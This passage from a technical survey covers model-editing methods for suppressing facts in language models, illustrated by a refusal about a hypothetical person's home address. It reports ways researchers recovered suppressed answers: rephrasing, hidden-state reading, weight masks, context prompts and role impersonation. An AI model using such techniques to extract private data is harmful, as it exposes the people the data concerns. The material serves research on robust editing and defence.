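They chose this position using a version of causal tracing that adds noise to the relation's tokens instead of the subject's. In GPT-2 XL, restoring one layer's contribution at the last relation token raised the right answer's probability by an average of 2.23 percentage points, compared with at most 0.06 at any other position. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the last relation token was also the last token of the prompt. The model makes its prediction from that token, so restoring a state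 there should help wherever the fact is stored.

Moving the edit creates the opposite problem, because prompts with the same relation and different subjects now have similar keys. With no other change, locality for other subjects fell to 35.1% in GPT-2 XL and 23.7% in GPT-J. Their method, RETS, therefore adds a term to ROME's formula:

$$\hat W=W+\Lambda\left((C+K_rK_r^\top)^{-1}k_*\right)^\top$$

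Here $K_r$ holds keys taken at the same position from prompts about other subjects, and $\Lambda$ again makes the matrix return exactly the new value. The term discourages changes along the directions of those keys.

To measure the effect on a subject's other facts, Liu and colleagues added a test to CounterFact. It asks another question about the edited subject and checks whether the right answer is still more probable than the edit's new object. The results, in percent, were:

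| Model and method | Rephrased prompts | Other subjects | Same subject, other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 96.4 | 76.0 | 41.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, RETS | 71.5 | 68.6 | 78.5 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.0 | 79.4 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J, RETS | 74.2 | 65.5 | 83.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, ROME | 93.4 | 77.4 | 53.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, RETS | 74.6 | 72.3 | 83.1 |

After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL preferred the edit's new object on about three in five of the other questions. For example, changing the footballer Lionel Messi's native language to Chinese also changed the model's answer for his club to Shanghai Shenhua. The same edit with RETS left that answer as Barcelona.

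RETS lost about 20 to 25 points on rephrased prompts, and its generated text was less fluent. Other methods in the comparison show a similar trade-off. In GPT-J, for example, MEND scored 99.2% on the subject's other facts but only 51.2% on rephrased prompts. Liu and colleagues tested only one edit at a time, so their results don't show whether many such edits can coexist.

### ALOE's gated edits

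A key determines both which inputs an edit reaches and how strongly it changes them. In ALOE (Addressed Low-rank Operator for Editing), Li and colleagues separate the two. Each edit gets an address vector, which determines when the edit applies, and a write vector, which carries the change. The edited layer then computes

$$F(h)=Wh+U\,g(h),\qquad g(h)=\phi\left(\alpha\odot(V^\top\bar h-\tau)\right)$$

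Here $h$ is the vector entering the output matrix $W$, and $\bar h$ is $h$ scaled to length 1. The columns of $V$ are the address vectors, and the columns of $U$ are the write vectors. Each edit has its own threshold in $\tau$ and sharpness in $\alpha$, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The function $\phi$ rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape, with gate values below 0.001 set to exactly 0.

Suppose an address vector has length 1, a threshold of 0.95 and a sharpness of 200. An input pointing in exactly the same direction as the vector opens the gate almost fully, while an input with a cosine similarity of 0.90 to the vector leaves it closed. An ungated linear update would apply 90% of the change to the second input.

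A gate cannot distinguish two questions at "Merrin" because $h$ is the same for both there. Li and colleagues instead build each address vector from the full request, so it can respond to later tokens, where $h$ also contains the relation.

To learn which questions belong to an edit, they train two linear maps, $Q$ and $K$, that score a query $x$ against the edit's request $t_i$:

$$s(x,t_i)=c\left\langle Qh(x),\ \frac{Kh(t_i)}{\|Kh(t_i)\|}\right\rangle$$

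where $c$ is a positive constant. Training raises the score for paraphrases of the request and lowers it for unrelated prompts. It also lowers the score for hard negatives, which are prompts about the same subject with a different relation. For an edit to Ada's home address, "Ada Merrin's profession is" would be a hard negative.

These scores give a first version of each address vector. Hidden states drift once a model starts generating its own text, so Li and colleagues next let the model continue the requests and record its hidden states. They adjust each address vector until every state that should open the gate (a valid state) scores higher than every state that should not (an invalid state). Calibration then sets the gate's threshold and sharpness. If the two groups are separable, the lowest-scoring valid state opens the gate to 0.9 and the highest-scoring invalid state leaves it shut.

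The write vectors come last, and all edits share one calculation:

$$U_0=\arg\min_{U}\ \|UG_+-Y\|^2+\lambda\,\|UG_-\|^2+\mu\,\|U\|^2$$

$Y$ holds the output change each edit needs, and $G_+$ and $G_-$ hold the gate openings for states inside and outside the edits' scope. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ limit unwanted changes and the size of the writes. Up to 100 steps of gradient descent then refine the result.

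This closely resembles MEMIT's objective, with gate openings in place of keys. The writes for Ada's home address and her profession don't interfere if each gate opens only for its own question. If both gates opened equally for both questions, $G_+$ would have two identical columns and the collision would return.

### The cost in rephrased questions

Li and colleagues tested ALOE on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets, writing between 839 and 1,301 edits at a time. Efficacy was between 0.955 and 0.999 and locality between 0.981 and 1.000 in all nine combinations. Generalisation was only 0.217 to 0.472.

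AlphaEdit showed almost the opposite pattern on Llama 3.1 8B, with generalisation of about 0.80 to 0.90 and locality of 0.33 to 0.58. On Llama 2, however, it had perfect locality on two of the datasets, with generalisation of 0.80 and 0.89, well above ALOE's. The locality scores don't separate an edited subject's other facts from unrelated facts, so they can't show which method would be safer for Ada's profession.

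A separate test addressed that question more directly, using 632 queries, each with 16 alternative requests about the same subject but with the wrong relation. The learned scores reached an AUC of 0.998, compared with 0.637 for unmodified hidden states. AUC is the probability that a matching pair scores higher than a non-matching one, so chance is 0.5. With the learned scores, 99.1% of the matching pairs and 4.2% of the others scored above a threshold fixed in advance. The model therefore contains the information needed to distinguish two questions about Ada, but extracting it reliably takes training.

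An address vector also has to depend on the subject's name. When Li and colleagues built the vectors from requests that left out the subject, the 632 edits had only 179 distinct vectors, so most edits shared a vector with at least one other edit.

The finished model did much worse on rephrasings than this test would suggest. In Llama 3.1 8B with 839 edits, the gates opened to an average of 0.860 on the original requests but only 0.057 on rephrased ones. This is possibly because the test used the learned maps, whereas the finished model uses address vectors that were later adjusted to states from the original requests. That adjustment may have narrowed the vectors to the original wording, but it is hard to leave out, because removing it lowered efficacy by 55.0 points. Removing calibration lowered efficacy by 24.8 points and locality by 96.5 points, while generalisation rose only slightly.

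Suppose a developer uses ALOE to make a model refuse "Ada Merrin's home address is". The efficacy score would be excellent, and the model would probably still give Ada's profession correctly. But someone who asks "Where does Ada Merrin live?" may well get the address, even without trying to get around the refusal. If the model refused 47% of rephrasings, the best generalisation ALOE achieved, and each outcome were independent, someone who tried five different wordings would have about a 98% chance of getting the address. This is only a rough guide, because real outcomes would be correlated and Li and colleagues tested new facts instead of refusals.

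Missing a paraphrase does less harm for an ordinary update than for a refusal, because the model only gives an outdated answer. For a refusal, a developer would need to train on far more paraphrases, including the yes-or-no questions that let a user confirm a guess. Yan and colleagues had argued that a model's own keys can't be both robust and specific. ALOE replaces those keys with trained ones, but in practice this has increased specificity and reduced robustness.

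### Choosing outside the edited weights

Other editors leave the original weights unchanged and use a separate component to determine whether an edit applies. That component can use the whole question as input, so Ada's name alone doesn't have to trigger the edit.

*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced SERAC, which stores each edit as text. A classifier estimates the probability that a new question falls within the scope of each stored edit. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, a second, smaller model answers using that edit. Otherwise, the original model answers.

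Mitchell and colleagues tested ten edits at a time on questions that were hard to classify, including true-or-false questions about the edited fact, similar to asking whether Ada lives at 14 Quarry Lane. The classifier correctly accepted 85.5% of the hard questions that an edit should cover and rejected 96.7% of those it should not. Its accuracy on easy questions was above 98%. A slower classifier that reads the question and the edit together raised SERAC's overall edit success from roughly 92–95% to 98.3%. The hard questions to reject were often about a similar subject, such as another ship, so they don't directly test whether the classifier can separate two facts about one person.

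GRACE, described in *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022), uses stored hidden states instead of text. It keeps a codebook in which each entry has a hidden state as its key, a replacement value and a radius. If a new input falls within the radius of the nearest key, the value replaces the layer's output at the final token of the prompt. If a new edit lands near an existing entry and has the same target answer, GRACE enlarges that entry's radius. If the target answer is different, GRACE gives each of the two keys a radius of half the distance between them.

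A refusal for Ada's home address and "teacher" for her profession could therefore be separate entries, as long as the keys come from a token after the relation. But halving the distance also shrinks the region where the refusal applies, so the refusal may cover fewer rephrasings.

WISE makes the choice inside one MLP layer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, copy the output matrix $W$ and train only the copy, $W'$. For an input $a$ to that matrix, they measure how much the two outputs differ:

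$$\Delta(a)=\|a(W'-W)\|_2$$

The model uses the copy if this difference exceeds the smallest value seen among the edits. Otherwise, it uses the original matrix. Training makes the difference large on edited questions and small on irrelevant ones. A developer could include benign questions about Ada among the irrelevant examples, although Wang and colleagues did not test this.

They compared these approaches on Llama 2 7B with 1,000 question-answering edits made in sequence. DEFER is a simplified version of SERAC.

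| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| MEMIT | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| DEFER | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| GRACE | 0.93 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.77 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

GRACE has ALOE's weakness to a greater degree. WISE has by far the best balance, though it forgot less than AlphaEdit in the unlearning comparison.

Hidden states may be a poor guide to meaning, which would help to explain GRACE's result. In *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing*, Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2024) found that prompts with similar words often lie closer together than prompts with the same meaning. "The twin city of Portsmouth is" can be nearer to "The twin city of Pittsburgh is" than the paraphrase "Pittsburgh is a twin city of" is. A radius wide enough to include the paraphrase then also includes the Portsmouth prompt.

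Their repair trains a small network to move paraphrases together and misleadingly similar prompts apart. After training, new paraphrases still tended to lie further from an edit than the training ones, and new irrelevant prompts tended to lie closer. A distance threshold that separates the training examples perfectly can therefore miss paraphrases in real use and apply the edit to irrelevant prompts.

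According to *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), weight edits disturb unrelated prompts more when those prompts share words with the edit. A test for Ada should therefore include questions such as "Jonas Pell's home address is" and "Ada Merrin's email address is", and also questions that look nothing like the edit.

All three editors need extra components when the model runs. With SERAC or GRACE, anyone who has the files can delete those components and recover the original model. This may be acceptable for a company that serves the model from its own computers, but it removes the main reason to prefer a weight edit to an output filter.

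### Refusing a category of question

A developer might prefer to make the model refuse a whole category, such as requests for private addresses, without naming Ada. *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes how to write this kind of refusal into the weights, so the edited model needs no separate classifier.

They first look for the parts of the MLP output matrices that matter most for refusing. To do this, they run the model on harmful prompts followed by the start of either a refusal or a compliant answer, and estimate how much each part contributes to the difference in its predictions. They then fine-tune two copies of the model, changing only the selected parts. One copy learns to refuse the harmful prompts and the other to comply. Subtracting the second copy's weights from the first's gives a direction of change, which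 they add to the original model:

$$\theta'=\theta_0+\alpha(\theta^+-\theta^-)$$

The change affects less than 5% of the parameters. Across six models and five categories, the edited models refused 14.2% to 92.8% of harmful prompts and 0.6% to 12.8% of harmless ones, except in one case where they refused 15.8% of harmless prompts. Results were good for crime, hate and sexual content but much weaker for health and legal advice, where it is less clear which questions are acceptable. On Llama 3.1 8B, the health edit refused 51.4% of the prompts it should refuse and 10.8% of the harmless ones.

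Kasliwal and colleagues attribute this selectivity to their choice of which parts to edit. In their best example, the crime edit to Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning all the output matrices led the model to refuse 86.0% of harmful requests and 15.4% of harmless ones, while changing only the selected parts gave 83.6% and 2.6%. But for sexual content on the same model, the selection nearly doubled refusals of harmless requests, from 3.8% to 7.2%, with no real gain in refusals of harmful ones. Editing the parts that had seemed least relevant lowered refusals of harmful requests by an average of 20 points on Llama 3.1 8B but by under 4 points on Gemma 3 4B. The selection therefore helps in some models and categories, but the evidence that refusal depends on those particular parts is mixed.

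An edit for one category also affects others. After the crime edit, Llama 3.1 8B refused at least 95% of test prompts about hate, legal advice and sexual content. This spread is useful when every prompt is harmful, but it suggests that the edits partly strengthen refusal in general. An edit that distinguishes two questions about one person would have to be much more selective than one that distinguishes crime from ordinary requests.

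Token inoculation instead lets the model keep the sensitive knowledge and teaches it when to express it. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, put a special token before hazardous sentences in a biology corpus and continue training the model on it. They then fine-tune the model on questions about the same material, teaching it to give the hazardous answer when the token comes just before the answer and to refuse when the token is absent. The company that serves the model never supplies the token, so users should get only refusals.

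On Qwen2.5 14B, this reduced accuracy on a hazardous-biology test from 79.2% to 17.9%, while the average on biology, virology and general-knowledge exams fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. Training on the refusals without the hazardous answers reduced hazardous accuracy to 1.9% but lowered the exam average to 47.9%. When the models had to write their own answers, the inoculated one refused 87.9% of hazardous questions but still refused 30.1% of ordinary virology questions. The model trained only to refuse did so on 48.2% of the virology questions.

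Lee and colleagues argue that a model refuses more precisely when it has learned the answer it should withhold. They tested this by varying the share of correct answers in the hazardous training data from 30% to 100%. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge refused more selectively, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs. This is evidence against removing Ada's home address from a model as a way to preserve its answers about her profession. Training the model on both the address and the refusal, using the same question, might work better.

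That would be ordinary training, not an edit, and Lee and colleagues did not test it on individual people. Typing the special token into a question doesn't help a user avoid refusals, which rose slightly, from 86.3% to 88.8%. The token takes effect at the start of the model's reply, where only whoever runs the model can put it. Anyone with the weights can run the model, so the protection applies only to models that a company keeps on its own servers.

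### When the answer depends on who is asking

None of these methods solves case (c), in which a personnel officer may see Ada's home address and an anonymous visitor may not. If both type the same question and the server adds nothing to it, every hidden state is the same for both, so an edit affects both answers in the same way. The server has to supply the user's identity, which it has from the login.

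Permission-aware methods supply the user's permissions separately and adjust the hidden states while the model answers. In *PERMIT*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the shifts caused by different permissions lie mostly along a few directions. In Qwen2.5 7B, 13 of the 3,584 dimensions accounted for 80% of the variation. PERMIT learns a small adjustment along such directions for each permission level, which kept leaks to between 0% and 2.5% of test questions and improved the accuracy of permitted answers by over 18%. In *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) use a method that needs no training. They average the hidden states for each role, and when a question's state is too far from the average for the user's role, they steer it back or refuse to answer. The success rate of attacks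 in which users impersonated another role fell from about 90% to between 8% and 10%, compared with around 30% when the access rules were only written into the system prompt. The steering made answers 10% to 25% slower, and the method assumes that the server has identified the user correctly.

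## Does an edit remove the knowledge or only hide it?

An edit mostly hides the knowledge. After a ROME or MEMIT edit, the original answer often remains in the model. Researchers have recovered it by rewording the question, reading the hidden states, and setting part of the edited matrix to zero. How much this matters for Ada's address depends on what the developer wants the edit to achieve.

### What a developer could mean by removal

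The easiest goal is to stop the model from stating the address when someone asks for it in an ordinary way. A harder goal is to stop anyone from getting the address by questioning the model, whatever they type. The hardest is to remove the address from the weights, so that someone who downloads the model and inspects it can't find it.

An edit at the last token of "Merrin" can achieve the first goal but only part of the second, because it acts only on prompts whose keys resemble the edited one. Yan and colleagues found that rephrasing a name usually lowers this similarity so much that a ROME edit applies less than half of its change. The edit also doesn't affect the prompt "The person who lives at 14 Quarry Lane is", which doesn't contain Ada's name. The model may well complete it with "Ada Merrin" if its training text stated the fact in that order.

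An edit of this kind cannot achieve the third goal. ROME's change to the matrix has rank one, so in GPT-2 XL it leaves the output unchanged along 6,399 of the 6,400 independent directions in key space. MEMIT edits several layers, but adds at most one direction per edit in each layer. Neither method changes the rest of the model, including the attention heads that store some facts in their own weights and the deeper layers that can often supply a fact a second time.

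### Twenty guesses at a deleted fact

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, ran an early test of the second and third goals. They count a fact as recovered if the right answer is among $B$ candidates that an attacker extracts from the model:

$$\text{AttackSuccess@}B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\left[y_i\in C_i\right],\qquad |C_i|=B$$

Here $y_i$ is the deleted answer to question $i$ and $C_i$ is the set of candidates. A candidate set can do harm even if only one answer in it is correct. An attacker may be able to check each candidate, as with a password, or act on all of them, such as by sending harassing emails to every possible address. The person the information is about may also object to any short list that contains the truth. If a model reliably gave 20 addresses and one was 14 Quarry Lane, Ada would be unlikely to accept that the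 developer had deleted it.

Patil and colleagues edited one fact at a time in GPT-J, using facts with single-token answers that the model gave correctly before the edit. They then tried to recover each answer in three ways. Two used the hidden states in the middle layers, where a deleted answer may rank highly before it drops out of the final prediction. For the third, they rephrased the question, which required no access to the weights. The table shows the percentage of CounterFact facts for which the answer was among 20 candidates. The middle column gives the result for the better of the two hidden-state methods.

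| Editing method and aim | From hidden states | From rephrased questions |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, output "dummy" | 37.7 | 29.0 |
| ROME, output a false answer | 99.8 | 20.1 |
| ROME, make the true answer improbable | 25.4 | 22.8 |
| ROME, maximum-entropy defence | 2.4 | 27.9 |
| MEMIT, output "dummy" | 72.6 | 49.3 |
| MEMIT, output a false answer | 98.8 | 36.4 |
| MEMIT, make the true answer improbable | 46.2 | 34.1 |
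| MEMIT, maximum-entropy defence | 39.0 | 50.8 |

The rows with "dummy" are closest to a refusal edit. After these edits with ROME, an attacker would have recovered 18% of the facts even with one candidate. After these edits with MEMIT, an attacker with 20 candidates would have recovered 89% of the facts from ZsRE. MEMIT's higher rates don't necessarily mean that spreading an edit over several layers is less secure, because its edits were also weaker. On CounterFact, they achieved 87.5% of the possible change in the target's probability, compared with 99.6% for ROME.

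These rates include lucky guesses. Many CounterFact questions ask for a language or a country, and a list of 20 common languages would contain most people's mother tongue without any help from the model. Nobody could guess a street address that way. An address also has several tokens, which would make it harder to read from the hidden states. The exact rates therefore probably don't apply to Ada, although an edit could still leave traces of the address in the hidden states.

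The maximum-entropy defence adds a second aim to the edit, which is to make the word rankings in the middle layers as uninformative as possible. With ROME, it nearly eliminated recovery from hidden states. However, accuracy on neighbouring facts fell by 6.3 points, compared with 3.8 for the plain "dummy" edit, and the defence did nothing against rephrased questions.

Patil and colleagues then tried adding paraphrases to the edit itself. This worked only when the attacker used exactly the same paraphrases. More forceful edits reduced recovery but changed accuracy on neighbouring facts by 27.8 points. For a refusal about Ada's address, the failure on new wordings matters most, because anyone can reword a question.

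### Prompts that bring the old answer back

Text before the question can also undo an edit. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to the plain prompt but returns to the old one in another context. In their example, a ROME edit makes LLaMA 3 8B name Donald Trump as president instead of Joe Biden. If the prompt first asks "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?", the edited model answers Biden again.

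The tests used three kinds of opening text: a question, the old answer repeated several times, and a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer. With the Wikipedia summary, the model returned to the old answer in 55.0% of cases after ROME edits, 52.8% after MEMIT and 72.5% after AlphaEdit. On plain prompts without opening text, AlphaEdit's efficacy was 100%.

These percentages are not estimates of how often edits fail in general, because Xie and colleagues kept only test cases in which a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND had already returned to the old answer. Every opening text is also about the old answer and normally contains it, so the method could help someone who already suspects that Ada lives at 14 Quarry Lane to confirm it, but not someone who has no idea where she lives.

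To find out which parts of the model bring the old answer back, Xie and colleagues replaced hidden states from the plain prompt with the corresponding ones from the longer prompt, one layer at a time. The replacements had an effect in two places. At the last subject token, in the earlier layers, the opening text weakened the new answer, but the old answer still ranked below it, so that position held little of the original knowledge. At the last token of the prompt, in the later layers, the old answer overtook the new one.

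Attention was mostly responsible for this second change. Some attention heads in the later layers added the old answer to the last position, while the MLPs tended to make it less probable. When Xie and colleagues switched off the most active of these heads, the old answer's probability fell by 16 to 25 percentage points across three models and two editing methods. The new answer's probability rose by just 3 to 14 points, so these heads are only part of the cause.

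The heads may store the original fact, or they might copy the old answer from the opening text. Switching them off would lower the old answer's probability in either case. Xie and colleagues' supplementary experiment on unlearning is more informative, because it replaced the passage about the answer with text optimised to bring the answer back. Heads in the later layers were again active, and removing their most relevant components lowered the answer's average probability from 54% to 29%, though the experiment had only 50 examples.

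Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) found in *The Tokens Remember* that unusual encodings of a question can bring back facts that editing or unlearning had suppressed, even when the question's wording stays the same.

### One mask for thousands of edits

*One Mask to Rule Them All* provides the strongest evidence that the original fact survives in the weights. The researchers trained a mask, a grid of ones and zeros the same size as the edited MLP output matrix. Wherever the mask has a zero, the edited weight becomes zero, so the mask can't restore the matrix from before the edit.

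Each mask was trained on up to 3,000 CounterFact edits at once, with the same mask applied to every edit. Training favoured masks that made the model prefer the original object, changed few weights and kept the model's predictions close to those before editing. The mask was then applied to edits not used in training. For MEMIT, it covered only one of the edited layers. The table shows how often the original object became more probable than the new one on these held-out edits.

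| Model | ROME: weights set to zero | ROME: original preferred | MEMIT: weights set to zero | MEMIT: original preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 4.5% | 74% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 8.8% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 7.9% | 70% |

Without the mask, the edited models preferred the original object in at most 7.2% of cases. A mask trained on other people's facts cannot encode that a particular person's mother tongue is French, so that information must come from the remaining weights.

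In Suresh and Hariharan's tests, GPT-2 XL preferred the original object in about 78% of CounterFact records before any edit, and LLaMA 3.2 3B did so in about 89%. The mask therefore returned GPT-2 XL roughly to its unedited rate. But a preference between two objects is weak evidence of knowledge. Before editing, GPT-2 XL gave the original object an average probability of only 4.5%, so in many cases the mask must have restored a slight preference rather than a fact the model would have stated.

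The researchers also explain how an edit hides the original fact. They measured how much each layer's MLP and attention added to the answer's score. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit raised the MLP's contribution at the edited layer from 0.13 to 4.55. Attention in later layers then added far more to the new answer's score than usual, while the later MLPs behaved much as they did for the original fact. The mask removed attention's extra contribution and left the later MLPs largely unchanged. When they made ROME edits with the mask already in place, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

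Some researchers conclude that an edit leaves the original fact in the weights but stops it from reaching the output. They attribute this to over-attention, in which later layers attend too much to an unusually strong signal from the edited layer.

The evidence that the old fact survives is better than the evidence for this mechanism. Attention can add more to an answer's score because the model attends more to the subject, or because the signal there is larger. In ordinary recall, attention already carries attributes from the subject's name to the end of the prompt, so it would carry a larger signal in the same way. This would also fit Xie and colleagues' results. The later attention layers may pass on whichever answer has more support, which is the new answer after a plain prompt and the old answer after a prompt that strengthens it.

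The original fact may even remain in the edited matrix. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) reports that most of an edit seems to lie in the few largest components of that matrix, while the smaller components may still encode the original object. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) showed in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* that comparing a model's weights before and after an edit can reveal what the developer edited.

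The original mask experiments did not include AlphaEdit, but *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (Baser, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same kind of mask restored GPT-2 XL's original top prediction for 78% of AlphaEdit edits. The paper also found that changing only the input, not the edited weights, could bring back original predictions. Across three models and five editing methods, the rate was 80% in the strongest version and 49% when the input had to be ordinary text.

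The measure counts any match with the unedited model's top prediction, even if that prediction was wrong, so not every match is a recovered fact. The same approach also improved factual recall in unedited models, by an average of 53.9% in relative terms. Some of the effect may therefore come from better recall in general. This makes little difference for Ada, because an input can only help a model recall her address if the address is still in the model.

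### Edits that later training wears away

An edit can also disappear without anyone trying to remove it. Companies often download a model and fine-tune it for their own purposes. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested how this affects earlier edits across 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data were common-sense and multi-step reasoning questions that did not target the edited facts.

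The table gives efficacy for 1,000 ZsRE edits, in percent. LoRA uses less compute than full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, because it trains only small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

| Model and editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 99.0 |
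| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 81.2 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 24.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 24.4 |

Full fine-tuning removed markedly more edits than LoRA in Llama 2 but almost none in GPT-J, although Cheng and colleagues state the difference as a general one. AlphaEdit's edits generally decayed more than MEMIT's. Cheng and colleagues explain this by saying that AlphaEdit writes into directions that ordinary inputs don't use, so fine-tuning can overwrite them without any penalty. This seems doubtful for full fine-tuning, because a plain gradient step changes a matrix only along the keys that the training examples produce, and so doesn't change directions those examples don't use.

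Changes elsewhere in the model are a more likely cause. An edit works only if earlier layers still produce the edited key and later layers still process the new value in the same way. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned only the layers of Llama 2 that AlphaEdit had not edited, efficacy for 1,000 CounterFact edits still fell from 100% to 60.3%.

They also report that fine-tuning only some of the layers removes more edits than fine-tuning all of them, but this conflicts with their other figures. Efficacy after fine-tuning all the layers was 90.6% in that experiment, but between 48.6% and 56.9% in their main results for the same model, method and number of edits.

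When an edit disappears, the original answer doesn't always return. One edit changed the engraver Laurent Cars's place of work from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered London. In another case, the original answer, India, did return. Cheng and colleagues found that the model often gives a common word of the right kind instead. If fine-tuning removed the refusal about Ada, the model might give her real address or confidently give someone else's.

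### Does keeping the benign facts keep the sensitive one?

The developer wants the model to keep answering questions about Ada's profession and employer, so the hidden state at "Merrin" must still contain a lot of information about her. Much of the information that helps the model produce her address may therefore remain too. This is an inference, since none of these experiments varied how many benign facts an edit preserved and then measured how often the sensitive answer came back.

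The results fit the inference but don't establish it. Original facts returned even after edits that made no attempt to protect the subject's other facts, so recovery doesn't depend on such protection. They may return simply because any edit to a few matrices leaves most of the model intact. In the comparison of refusal edits with unlearning, AlphaEdit preserved far more than ROME and MEMIT and left slightly more of the answers that were meant to be forgotten. However, ROME and MEMIT had damaged those models too badly for a fair comparison.

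Xie and colleagues' results count against the simplest version of the inference. If the old answer survived mainly in the subject's hidden state, it should have ranked highly at the last subject token, but it didn't. Attention in later layers seemed to supply it instead. A broader version could still be right, because those layers also help to answer benign questions, so disabling them to hide the address would probably lose some of those answers too.

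A rich hidden state also doesn't have to contain every fact about a person. "Architect" and "Quarry Lane" might depend on directions that overlap very little, so a more precise method could remove one and keep the other. The maximum-entropy defence shows that an edit can remove most traces of an answer from the hidden states without ruining the model. But Patil and colleagues checked the damage only on random facts and on facts about other subjects, so we don't know what that defence would do to Ada's profession.

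Benign facts may also preserve a sensitive one more directly, by implying it. *ThinkEval* (2025) tests whether a model still reveals an edited fact through a chain of questions about connected facts. In a case study of AlphaEdit, the original fact still leaked this way in more than 80% of the samples. Suppose the model refuses to give Ada's address but still says that she works from home and that her office is at 14 Quarry Lane. Leaving those related facts unchanged would be a fault in an ordinary update, but here the developer may have kept them on purpose, as benign answers. Removing every trace of the address from the hidden state at "Merrin" would not stop this leak. The developer would also have to make the model refuse some questions about the related facts.
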